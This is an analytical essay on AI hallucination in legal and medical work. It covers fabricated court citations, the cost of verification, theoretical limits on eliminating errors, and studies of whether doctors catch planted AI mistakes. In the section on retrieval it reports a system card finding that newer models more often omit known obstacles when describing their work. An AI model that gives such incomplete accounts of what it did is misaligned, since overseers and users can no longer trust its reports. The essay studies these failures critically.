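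The true number of incidents is certainly higher. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog written mostly by law professors, gave three reasons in April, after Charlotin's database had listed 17 American decisions from a single day. Many hallucinations go unnoticed, judges don't mention all the ones they notice, and most American decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings rarely reach the databases that Charlotin and others can search. Counts also depend on which cases are included. The barrister Matthew Lee includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones, and his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 cases for the United Kingdom in October.

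Most of the cases in the database involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). This makes the database weaker evidence about experts than its size suggests, because most of its cases didn't involve one. The cases still pose a problem for the safety-net view, which assumes that a specialist checks the model's work before it reaches the court. For someone who can't afford a lawyer, the model may be the only help available, and its errors reach the judge and the opponent directly.

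### The time that checking takes

Suppose the expert does check everything. The client is then fairly safe, but the checking may use up the time that the tool saved.

Hospitals want AI to draft doctors' messages to patients. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) trained models on almost all of a set of 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians at a large American hospital system, and tested drafts on about 700 messages. For each message, they measured how much a clinician would have to delete from and add to the model's draft to turn it into a reply that a clinician had written.

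Seegmiller and colleagues tested commercial models on 100 messages. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given instructions on what a good reply covers, did best. Only 20% of what it wrote matched the clinician's reply, and it covered 43% of what the clinician had said. The researchers combine the two figures into a score of 0.26, which they interpret as a 26% reduction in editing.

Dartmouth's own account, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, goes further and reports that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than they would writing from scratch. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and one of the researchers, thinks this can happen when 75% of a message needs editing, and guesses that the figure must fall below 30% before drafts help substantially. Gemini's drafts would be above 30%. But the researchers didn't time anyone, and no clinician edited a draft. Yet doctors Burdick works with say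 that drafts save them about 25% of their time on shorter messages, and he thinks that drafts from the models the team adapted could save a busy clinician an hour or two a day.

Hallucination also doesn't explain all this editing. One clinician's reply, used as the draft for another clinician, scored 0.24, slightly worse than Gemini. Doctors differ in what they tell patients, so much of the editing would remain even if a model never wrote anything false.

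The drafts' omissions were more worrying. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while the study's smaller models, without special prompting or training, did so in 2%. In one exchange, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she constantly felt sick. The AI suggested telling her that the medication might require some adjustment in diet. The doctor deleted this and asked whether she could be pregnant.

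In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that any gain in efficiency from AI brings a correspondingly greater need to check its output by hand, so the net value to lawyers is often negligible. He says this is because the tools have no grasp of reality and lack transparency. A lawyer sees only the question and the answer, and has a professional duty not to take the answer on trust. In a newspaper version, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he calls the paradox a hypothesis, which is accurate because he has no data on how long lawyers' work takes.

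An invented example shows what the hypothesis depends on. Suppose a lawyer needs 300 minutes to research and write a memo by hand, and only 60 to prompt a model and tidy up its draft. The memo makes 30 claims that need support. Then

net saving = 240 − (minutes spent checking)

and the lawyer breaks even at eight minutes per claim. If every source is real and reading the relevant passage takes five minutes, checking takes 150 minutes and the tool saves 90. Now suppose that three of the 30 sources are fabrications. The lawyer needs 30 minutes to be sure that each one doesn't exist, and another 20 to find a real authority to replace it. Checking now takes 135 minutes for the real sources and 150 for the false ones, 285 in all, and the lawyer would have finished 45 minutes sooner without the tool.

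So three fabrications can make a useful tool useless. Eliminating them saves the full 240 minutes only if the lawyer knows that the tool has become perfectly accurate. Otherwise, the 150 minutes of checking remain. This is perhaps the best argument for trying to eliminate hallucination rather than just reduce it, because more than half of the possible benefit comes from being able to stop checking. But it also means the developer has to convince the lawyer as well as fix the model.

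*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a response on the Canadian legal website Slaw, objects that there is no paradox because lawyers verify everything anyway, including memos from junior colleagues. This is a good point. If a partner would also spend 150 minutes checking a junior's memo, that time counts on both sides. The junior's memo then takes 450 minutes of the firm's time and the AI's takes 345, even with three fabrications, so the tool saves 105 minutes. A lawyer who commented on the piece replied that made-up cases take much longer to check than real ones. The example already allows for this by adding 30 minutes per fabrication, but at about an hour each, the saving would fall to about 15 minutes.

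A firm can also keep the saving by checking less, and may feel that it has to. The patent attorney firm Marks & Clerk points out that if the market forces lawyers to cut their fees because they use AI, each lawyer has to take on more work and has less time to review it.

These calculations cover only the claims the memo makes. Williams argues that the only way to find an authority the memo leaves out is to redo the work the tool was supposed to do. That would take the lawyer roughly the original 300 minutes, on top of the 60 already spent.

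### Errors that an expert cannot predict

The third argument against hallucination is that a language model's errors follow no pattern that an expert can learn, so the expert can't tell which claims to check. People delegate to unreliable colleagues all the time, but they can learn those colleagues' weaknesses. A partner who knows that a junior is good on the facts but careless about deadlines can check the deadlines and trust the rest. If five of the memo's 30 claims concern deadlines, checking takes 25 minutes instead of 150.

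Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, says a lawyer would need to know how often a tool fails at a given task, how serious the failures are and how likely someone is to catch them. He finds that no such body of evidence exists for legal AI. Studies have measured how often particular tools fail at a particular moment, but not how serious the errors are or how easily people detect them. Without that evidence, a lawyer has to check everything or risk missing an error.

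Experience is a poor guide to how far to trust these tools because they keep changing. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 hallucinated legal citations about five times as often as the best version of the older GPT-4o. A lawyer who had spent a year learning to trust the older model would have been badly prepared for the newer one.

Deloitte's case shows how hard it is to guess which tasks are safe to give a model. Tidying footnotes seems low-risk, especially when the model has the complete list of sources, so an experienced consultant would reasonably have saved the most careful review for the analysis of the computer code.

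Still, "no pattern" is too strong. Charlotin observes that legal citations always have the same format, which makes it easy for a model to follow the template and produce fakes. Lawyers have known this since 2023, and anyone can learn to be suspicious of citations. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) treats legal hallucinations as a foreseeable engineering risk rather than random glitches. Knowing that some citations will be false narrows the checking to citations, but a lawyer still has to check every one.

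A lawyer usually asks for cases that support the client's position, so a model that invents a case will tend to invent a helpful one. Marks & Clerk warn that reviewers scrutinise information less when it confirms what they expected. If so, errors are most likely to appear where reviewers are least inclined to look for them.

### The missing baseline

None of this shows that AI makes professional work worse overall. The 2,184 cases do not give an error rate, since nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants have prepared with AI. That number has clearly grown fast. Williams cites a study of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which detection software flagged about 1% of those from 2023 and about 18% of those from 2026 as containing AI-generated text. Such software makes mistakes, but if the trend is even roughly right, the number of incidents could have risen steeply while the risk in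 each AI-assisted filing fell.

The evidence for the comparison with unaided professionals is even weaker. Marks & Clerk conclude that there are only poor records of how often lawyers cited cases they hadn't fully read, or doctors misread test results, before AI. The Slaw piece claims that litigators have for decades copied citations from old documents and relied on headnotes, the short summaries printed above a judgment, without reading the judgment, but it gives no figures. The lawyer who commented on it offers only personal experience, having never seen this in more than 30 years of practice.

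The closest these sources come to a baseline is Seegmiller and colleagues' comparison of clinicians with one another, which measures disagreement, not error. It still shows why a baseline is needed, because without it a score of 0.26 would have looked like strong evidence against the AI.

Sullivan & Cromwell's list of corrections also mixes the AI's errors with human ones. The employment department's later audit of Deloitte's footnotes quite possibly does too. It found a Senate report credited to the wrong committee and a newspaper article with the wrong date. People made mistakes like these long before chatbots. If AI had only replaced these mistakes with the same number of similar ones, it would be odd to call hallucination a special defect.

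Fabrication is harder to excuse in this way. A lawyer who finds a case by searching a library or database may misread it, but the case is real. Honest researchers working by hand seldom cite books that do not exist. The lack of a human baseline therefore matters much less for invented sources than for misstatements and omissions, where human experts might well be just as bad.

### Lawyers who checked nothing

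The two sides draw opposite conclusions from the same court cases. Many of the lawyers whom courts have punished never checked their citations. Judge Scott Schlegel, who serves on the American Bar Association's AI task force, told AFP, "Just do your job and read the cases." *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* argues that in every documented incident, the technical failure triggered a deeper ethical failure by a person. On this reading, the cases are not evidence against the safety net, because these lawyers never used it.

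Their opponents reply that a safeguard which depends on busy people doing tedious work will fail whenever they don't, and that this failure is part of the risk. A little algebra makes the disagreement clearer. The detection rate q is the product of two numbers:

q = s × d

Here s is the share of wrong outputs that someone checks, and d is the share of those that the reviewer catches and corrects. Suppose that 10% of citations are false and that a proper check leads to the correction of 95% of them. If lawyers check every citation, 0.5% are still wrong when they reach the court. If they check only 60%, q (s times d) falls to 57% and 4.3% are still wrong, more than eight times as many. Those who blame the lawyers are right that checking works in this example, but those who blame the software are also right that the court still receives the 4.3%. The example doesn't show whether anything other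 than better software can raise s, though training and a strict office manual evidently weren't enough at Sullivan & Cromwell.

The best-known case does not clearly support either view. In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in 2023, two lawyers filed a brief citing at least six non-existent decisions that ChatGPT had generated. When the court and the opposing side challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted purported copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm.

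A Louisiana case from May 2026 is a more direct test of the idea that errors keep people alert. A law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft of a lawyer's brief, which is the kind of warning that, on the safety-net view, should lead people to check more carefully. The lawyer then asked Claude, which had written the draft, to correct the errors, and filed the new version without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were either absent from the decisions cited or misrepresented them. Other lawyers who got the same warning may have read their drafts and fixed them, but a court would have had no reason to write a decision about it.

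## Whether hallucination can be eliminated

The Louisiana lawyer trusted Claude to remove its own errors from a brief, and seven bad quotations reached the judge. A better model might have left none. Whether developers could build one that never hallucinates is partly a mathematical question, and the two best-known answers seem to conflict. In 2024 three computer scientists in Singapore proved that hallucination is inevitable for every language model. A year later Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang argued in the OpenAI paper on why models hallucinate that it is inevitable only for a base model, one trained only to predict text.

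### Right answers that no model can learn

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) study a simplified world in which every question has exactly one right answer, and some computer program can work it out. A model can train on any number of questions and their right answers. It counts as hallucinating if, however long it trains, it still gets at least one question wrong.

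Their proof uses the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor devised in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Put the models in a list, ask them all the same questions and write down what they answer. With three models and three yes-or-no questions, the result might look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | yes |
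| Model B | no | **no** | yes |
| Model C | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Right answer | no | yes | no |

The right answers are the reverse of the entries in bold, so model A is wrong about question 1, model B about question 2 and model C about question 3. The same method works in the full proof, where the lists never end and each model has a row for every stage of its training. A computer can work out the right answer to question 500, for example, by running the model in row 500 on that question and giving a different answer. No model on the list ever learns all the right answers, whatever its design or training.

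Xu and colleagues then prove a stronger result. If questions can have many possible answers, the recipe can give each question a right answer that differs from the answers of every model up to that point in the list. Each model is then wrong about the question at its own place in the list and every question after it. Since a list can contain just one model, every model has some set of right answers that it cannot learn. They conclude that no model can eliminate its own hallucinations by checking itself, the solution the Louisiana lawyer was hoping for, though checking may well reduce them.

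The proof is sound, but it has little to do with *Dunmore*. It shows that each model will get some set of questions wrong, but the questions it constructs are ones nobody would ask. It doesn't show that a model must get the deadline for a civil appeal wrong. The argument also applies to any program that learns from examples in this way, not just language models, so it can't explain why chatbots invent court cases.

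Xu and colleagues give some more natural examples. One is to list every string of a given length that uses only two letters. At 50 letters there are more than a quadrillion strings, and no existing model could write them out, so the sensible reply would be that the list is too long.

Strictly, that reply counts as a hallucination, because the formal definition covers any output other than the right answer. But Xu and colleagues write in their discussion that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that a model may decline any number of questions before it answers one. They also accept that their theorem does not apply to a model that gets information from outside its training examples, such as from a database. They consider it an open problem whether such help works on a large scale.

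### Facts that a model has seen once

OpenAI's researchers show that a base model will make some errors even under the generous assumption that its training text contains none.

Their idea is that writing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Mix true statements with an equal number of random false ones, and sort them by whether the model gives each more than a certain probability. If the model's probabilities sort them badly, it will also write falsehoods:

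error rate ≥ 2 × (share sorted wrongly) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid responses to a question and E is the number of wrong ones. For a birthday, V is 2 (the right date and "I don't know") and E is 364, so V/E is tiny. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between how often the model's own text passes the probability threshold and how often real text does. Ordinary training makes this gap small. With both terms small, a base model that misclassifies 10% of statements should produce errors at least about 20% of the time.

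For facts that follow no pattern, the researchers can use a method from Alan Turing to estimate the minimum error rate from the training data. If 20 of a birdwatcher's first 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The researchers also show that a calibrated model can come close to that minimum.

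The same reasoning suggests that a model is less likely to hallucinate about a famous Supreme Court ruling, which thousands of documents discuss, than about a trial court's decision that one document mentions. This weakens the complaint that hallucinations follow no pattern an expert can learn. But a lawyer cannot look up how often a case appeared in the training data, and can only roughly estimate the risk from how obscure the case is.

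Other errors come from weaknesses in the model rather than from rare facts. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word and correctly counted one. A better model can fix a mistake like that, but no model can work out a stranger's birthday without having been given the date.

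The formula also explains why the researchers think only base models must hallucinate. A model can avoid errors if δ is large, meaning that its probabilities no longer match those of ordinary text, and later training can make δ large. Their example is a program that has a fixed database of answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to any question these can't answer. It would never hallucinate, but it would answer too few questions for most lawyers to find it useful.

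A follow-up, *Innovation* (2026), points out that the 2024 work by Kalai and Vempala, where the birthday estimate comes from, defines a "fact" as whatever the source documents contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks, even a true one. The 2025 version avoids this by dividing statements directly into valid ones and errors, but outside examples like birthdays, someone still has to decide which statements are valid.

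### Grading that rewards a guess

After the first stage, developers train models further, partly to make them more accurate. OpenAI's researchers think hallucinations persist through this further training because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while a model that abstains has none. Of ten popular tests the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the other gave only partial credit.

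They propose telling the model how sure it should be before it answers. If the threshold is t, a correct answer earns one point, abstaining earns nothing and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability c can then expect

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if c is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75 an error costs three points (the paper prints two, but its formula gives three). A model that is 90% sure should answer, because it can expect 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points. At 75% it breaks even, and at 50% it can expect to lose a point. An error costs one point at a threshold of 0.5 and nine at 0.9.

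Some school exams and other researchers' hallucination tests have used similar penalties. The new part of the proposal is to state the threshold in the question and include it in the mainstream tests that developers compete on. The researchers argue that adding another hallucination test would achieve little if a model that presents guesses as fact still scores highest on all the others.

The remedy works only if something in the model tracks how likely it is to be right. In Chen and Wang's experiment, the confidence Qwen2.5 expressed had almost no relation to how much it had invented. But charts reproduced in the OpenAI paper show that GPT-4 did have this information, at least on multiple-choice questions. Before its later training, the probabilities it gave its answers closely matched how often they were right. The later training made the match worse.

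### What abstention costs

Abstention removes most of the conflict between the two results. A model can decline to answer when asked one of Xu and colleagues' impossible questions, or for a birthday that was not in its training data, so its error rate could be zero. A program that declines every question also has an error rate of zero, so the important measure is how many useful answers a model gives up.

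OpenAI illustrated this in 2025 with two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard. The first three rows of the table give the results per 100 questions. The rows below them give the scores under the proposed penalties, and the last column shows a program that always abstains.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24 | 22 | 0 |
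| Wrong | 75 | 26 | 0 |
| Unanswered | 1 | 52 | 100 |
| Score without penalty | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| Score at t = 0.5 | −51 | −4 | 0 |
| Score at t = 0.75 | −201 | −56 | 0 |

Under ordinary grading, o4-mini scores slightly higher than GPT-5-thinking-mini, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-thinking-mini left more than half the questions unanswered and still got nearly as many right, so abstaining mostly prevented wrong answers. But it should have abstained far more often, because the answers it did give were wrong more often than right. Under either penalty, a program that abstained on every question would have outscored it. Applying a penalty is a little unfair to both models, since nobody had told them about one and the questions were harder than most.

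A model that leaves a gap instead of inventing a source can save a professional a good deal of time. In the earlier example of a memo with 30 claims, three fabrications made using the tool 45 minutes slower than working by hand. If the model had instead marked those three claims as unsupported, the lawyer would have spent 135 minutes checking the 27 real sources and 20 minutes filling each gap, and the tool would have saved 45 minutes.

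Abstention does much less to prevent omissions. The memo on the veterans' department stated the 30-day rule correctly, and a model's confidence in that sentence would have been justified. The memo left out the 60-day exception because the model never checked for one, so it had no occasion to abstain.

### What retrieval adds

Retrieval gives the model documents to draw on, so it has to guess less often. This avoids the limit set by Xu and colleagues' theorem and helps with the rare facts that a base model gets wrong. OpenAI's researchers accept that retrieval reduces hallucination, but warn that ordinary grading still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing useful.

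Lawyers have had such tools for several years, and some vendors advertised them as free of hallucinated citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford tested this claim in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), using 2024 versions of the products and about 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%. GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on about 43%, so retrieval reduced hallucination but, contrary to the advertising, didn't eliminate it.

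Lexis+ AI was more useful than Ask Practical Law AI, although both had a hallucination rate of 17%. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI refused or gave an incomplete answer to more than 60%.

These products have changed since, and newer tests set longer tasks. In one from Harvey, a legal software company, a model must find the relevant facts in several documents and produce work that meets every requirement of a brief. One serious factual mistake, such as a made-up citation, reduces the score on the main measure to zero, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Astra, its newest flagship model, passed more than twice as often as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and that a version configured for lawyers did better still.

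This is real progress on work that resembles a lawyer's. But it doesn't measure how often either model invents a citation, since a submission can also fail by missing a requirement. The scoring also follows only half of what OpenAI's researchers recommended. A memo that admits to finding no authority for a required point presumably fails too, so a model loses nothing by inventing one that the grader might miss.

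OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures hallucination on cases that users flagged. These cases come from real conversations, but users can flag only the errors they notice, and the errors that experts miss are the ones that do the damage. The system card for GPT-6.2, which the newsletter thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. For example, a model that couldn't open one of five contracts might summarise the other four without mentioning the fifth.

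### One medical note in three

The most detailed recent count of errors in a working professional product comes from medicine. AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, which a doctor then signs. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. None of the consultations involved a real patient.

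One AI model searched the notes for possible errors. It proposed 13,678 and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then compared each of these with the transcript, under instructions to reject any they defensibly could, and a third model broke ties. This left 618 findings, many of them duplicates, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one.

Mistakes about allergies and medication were common, and so were invented details of the patient's identity. Two of the products included physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls. In one call the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, and the note still recorded an examination and described the patient's rash. A doctor who only skims that note before signing it puts a fabricated observation into the medical record.

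The products had no access to a patient record, which in a hospital would often supply the name and date. Excluding invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. But the strict procedure probably missed real problems. A physician on the team reviewed nine candidates that the models had rated important and then rejected, and judged all nine genuine. The same physician upheld 20 of 21 accepted findings without knowing which ones the models had accepted, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in another sample.

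Doctors also make errors in their notes. Fox and colleagues cite Palm and colleagues, who work for a scribe vendor and found hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and in 20% of the notes that physicians wrote for the same encounters. The court cases lack this kind of baseline. A vendor's study of its own product deserves some suspicion, although this one found that the product did worse than physicians. If the comparison is roughly right, having physicians write the notes instead would still leave about two thirds as many notes with hallucinations, at least by that study's standard.

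### Why the rates cannot be compared

Ranking these numbers, from 6.57% for legal citations through legal research to 31% for medical notes, would be a mistake because error rates depend on how strictly errors are counted. Fox and colleagues had a model review the same sample of candidate errors twice, changing only its instructions. It confirmed 9.3% of the candidates under strict instructions and 79.0% under lenient ones. The share of sampled notes containing an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. A hospital therefore could not tell which of two vendors' scribes was more accurate by comparing a strict count for one with a lenient count for the other.

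Tests also define hallucination differently. Liu and colleagues counted citations to cases that didn't exist or had the wrong name, while the Stanford team also counted real cases that didn't support the answer. One part of *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tests whether models abstain when they have no evidence, and any answer there counts as a hallucination, even a correct one.

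Whether a rate counts sentences or notes matters just as much. Fox and colleagues mention that 50 doctors annotated almost 13,000 sentences from AI-written notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. If errors fall independently, 26% of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one (1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁰), which is much closer to the 31% figure for notes.

Even one organisation's figures can mislead if its test changes. The software company Vectara ranks models by how often their summaries contain information that the original lacks. In August 2025 the leading companies' models ranged from about 0.8% to 4.9%, according to TechRepublic's *AI Models Least & Most Likely to Invent Information*. By July 2026 the consulting firm AlixPartners was quoting 3% to 14% for the best models on the same leaderboard. The rates were higher because Vectara had replaced its short news articles with longer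 and harder documents.

The software around a model can change its score too. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a set of abstract puzzles with OpenAI's own adapter and 62.7% with the standard one. The puzzles don't measure hallucination, but a law firm that buys a model through a vendor's interface similarly can't be sure that the model's published scores apply to that interface.

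### Right once and right every time

Most published scores come from asking each question once. An expert who uses a tool every day needs to know whether it will answer correctly again when the question is worded slightly differently.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured the difference with 544 prompts that most people would find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, and every family was within their ability. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants. The gap was at least 7.6 percentage points for every model and 80.1 for the weakest.

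These figures exaggerate the risk for someone who works with text. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and the researchers built each family from a prompt that at least one of five models had already failed. Miscounting coffee mugs is also a simpler failure than fabricating a case. But models are inconsistent on text too. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) studied models' answers to reworded questions. The median model got about 94% of a set of school arithmetic problems right, but 18% of those correct answers became wrong under at least one other wording, and 64% of its wrong answers became right under at least one other wording. Many errors therefore occur on problems that the model can solve but doesn't solve reliably. Developers have a better chance of fixing these errors than those about facts the model has never seen.

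Small error rates also add up over a long piece of work. If each of the memo's 30 claims has an independent 97% chance of being right, the chance that they all are is 0.97³⁰, or about 40%. OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on analysts' questions about real spreadsheets and reports and, according to IBTimes UK, said the model got 62.5% of them right on all five attempts. It therefore got more than a third of the questions wrong at least once.

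### Are the errors permanent?

Many advisers to business have concluded that hallucination cannot be eliminated. AlixPartners' *Why AI Is Still Confidently Wrong* (2026) argues that a model that produces a falsehood is working as designed, so its errors are not defects and nobody can engineer them out. It recommends that companies manage the risk at board level, keep people in the checking process and avoid using language models where errors would be critical. Storchan's essay in the French journal Le Grand Continent, *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations* (2026), also treats hallucination as a structural feature of the technology.

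Both cite OpenAI's paper "Why Language Models Hallucinate" in support, but both overstate what it shows. The paper rejects the claim that hallucination is inevitable in general, and its analysis does not depend on models predicting one word at a time. It argues that errors are a natural result of the first stage of training and that search and reasoning won't remove them all. But it attributes the persistence of confident errors largely to how models are graded, which people can change.

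AlixPartners reports that Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in 2026, checks its own reasoning before it answers and responds "I don't know" more often. It also reports that the model makes about as many errors as before but presents fewer of them confidently. Kim and colleagues' definition of hallucination excludes errors that come with a warning, so by that definition the model hallucinates less.

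The long-run trend is downward but uneven. In Liu and colleagues' tests, which gave every model the same prompts, false citations became far rarer between GPT-3.5 and the best GPT-4o version, then more common again with GPT-5.1. Extrapolating from the early decline would have wrongly predicted that the problem would be nearly gone by now. AlixPartners quotes a study in which ChatGPT invented 69% of the references it proposed, but that is more than ten times GPT-5.1's rate in Liu and colleagues' tests, so it can't fairly represent current models.

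It is too strong to say that hallucination can't be eliminated, but a firm buying software this year can reasonably plan as if it can't. Developers can already eliminate errors in a narrow tool that answers from a fixed list and otherwise abstains. Where a computer can check every step, as with formal proofs, they can get the errors that survive checking close to zero. For a general assistant that drafts memos and medical notes, none of the current error rates is near zero, though there is no proof that they can't get there.

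Storchan has a better argument for expecting trouble to continue. People are giving models longer tasks, so more claims need checking, and human verification doesn't scale to match. Suppose developers cut the error rate per claim from 3% to 0.3%. The chance that a 30-claim memo contains no errors then rises from 40% to 91%. But if a lawyer then asks for a 300-claim report, the chance that it contains no errors is only 41%.

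Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, similarly argues that growth in the number of documents can outweigh a lower error rate. The number of errors that get through a court or patent office in a year equals the number of submissions multiplied by the residual error, p(1 − q). If the error rate p halves while submissions triple, 50% more errors get through, even if reviewers are as careful as before. Naito's model is theoretical, but submissions can grow on this scale. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press attributed the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Developers would have to cut the error rate by 63% to keep an increase like that from raising the number of errors.

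Naito thinks the total number of errors is what matters in fields where errors do severe harm. That makes sense for the patent office, which has to deal with every bad patent it grants. But a client filing one appeal has more reason to care about the error rate, and is better off when it halves, no matter how many other people use the tool.

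## Whether experts catch the errors

Even if the error rate halves, a client still depends on the lawyer to notice the remaining errors. The detection rate, q, is hard to measure in ordinary work because nobody can count the errors that everyone overlooked. Researchers therefore plant errors or deliberately give wrong advice, so they know what the reviewer should have found. The best evidence of this kind comes from studies of doctors.

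### Errors planted in messages to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 practising primary care physicians 18 messages from fictional patients, each with an AI-drafted reply. The physicians edited the replies as they saw fit before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. One got the name of a medication wrong, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

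In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted messages, four of which contained planted errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts. At least 13 of them missed each error, and only one corrected all four. The share of drafts with errors (p) was therefore 22%, and the share of those errors that physicians caught (q) was about a third, so about 15% of the messages still contained a planted error when the physicians sent them.

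Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the erroneous drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft and left the error in. A hospital that used edits to measure whether its doctors were checking the drafts would have counted those edits as successful checks. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

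The experiment was small, with only four errors, and the physicians knew that no real patient would read their replies. It also didn't measure how many mistakes they would have made writing the replies themselves. In real clinics, many drafts never reach a patient. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 healthcare professionals in New York City and found that they used only 19.4% of the drafts. This doesn't show that they were rejecting bad drafts, because the system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered.

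### Deliberately wrong diagnoses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. The 44 participants were physicians registered in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

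Half of the physicians got recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. The first group put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second. Their diagnostic reasoning scores were 84.9% and 73.3%, respectively.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because they include the three cases where the advice was sound. If the second group did as well as the first on those three, it would have got only about 62% of the flawed cases right, a drop of almost 29 percentage points. Physicians would still have reached the right diagnosis in most of these cases, either despite the wrong advice or without looking at it. Their training in AI's weaknesses did not fully protect them from its errors. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice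 was worse than none.

Other doctors have resisted wrong advice much better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without an AI model's predictions. The model was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 readings made with its help, and the pathologists did harm by adopting its mistake in only 12, under the researchers' strict definition of harm. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) similarly found that physicians rarely switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one when the system erred. These switches tended to occur when physicians saw the system's output early and had little help interpreting it.

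Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. A pathologist who would have been wrong anyway has not been harmed by the model, whereas Biro and colleagues counted every error that a physician failed to fix. Pathologists can also check a prediction immediately against the slide in front of them, which is much easier than working out what a reply to a patient should have mentioned.

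### How far experience protects

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that seemed to come from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions and made some wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews this experiment along with other studies of AI and doctors' reasoning. The table shows how often the radiologists were right.

| Radiologists | With right advice | With wrong advice |
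|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the advice was correct. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, so the safety-net view is correct that expertise protects patients. But even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after wrong advice, on a task they had done for years.

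The experiment compared reading with correct advice to reading with wrong advice, but not to unaided reading. Some of the drop may therefore reflect the lack of correct advice rather than the influence of wrong advice, and some of the mammograms may have been hard to read. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weakly designed ones, and that it doesn't establish how large the effect is.

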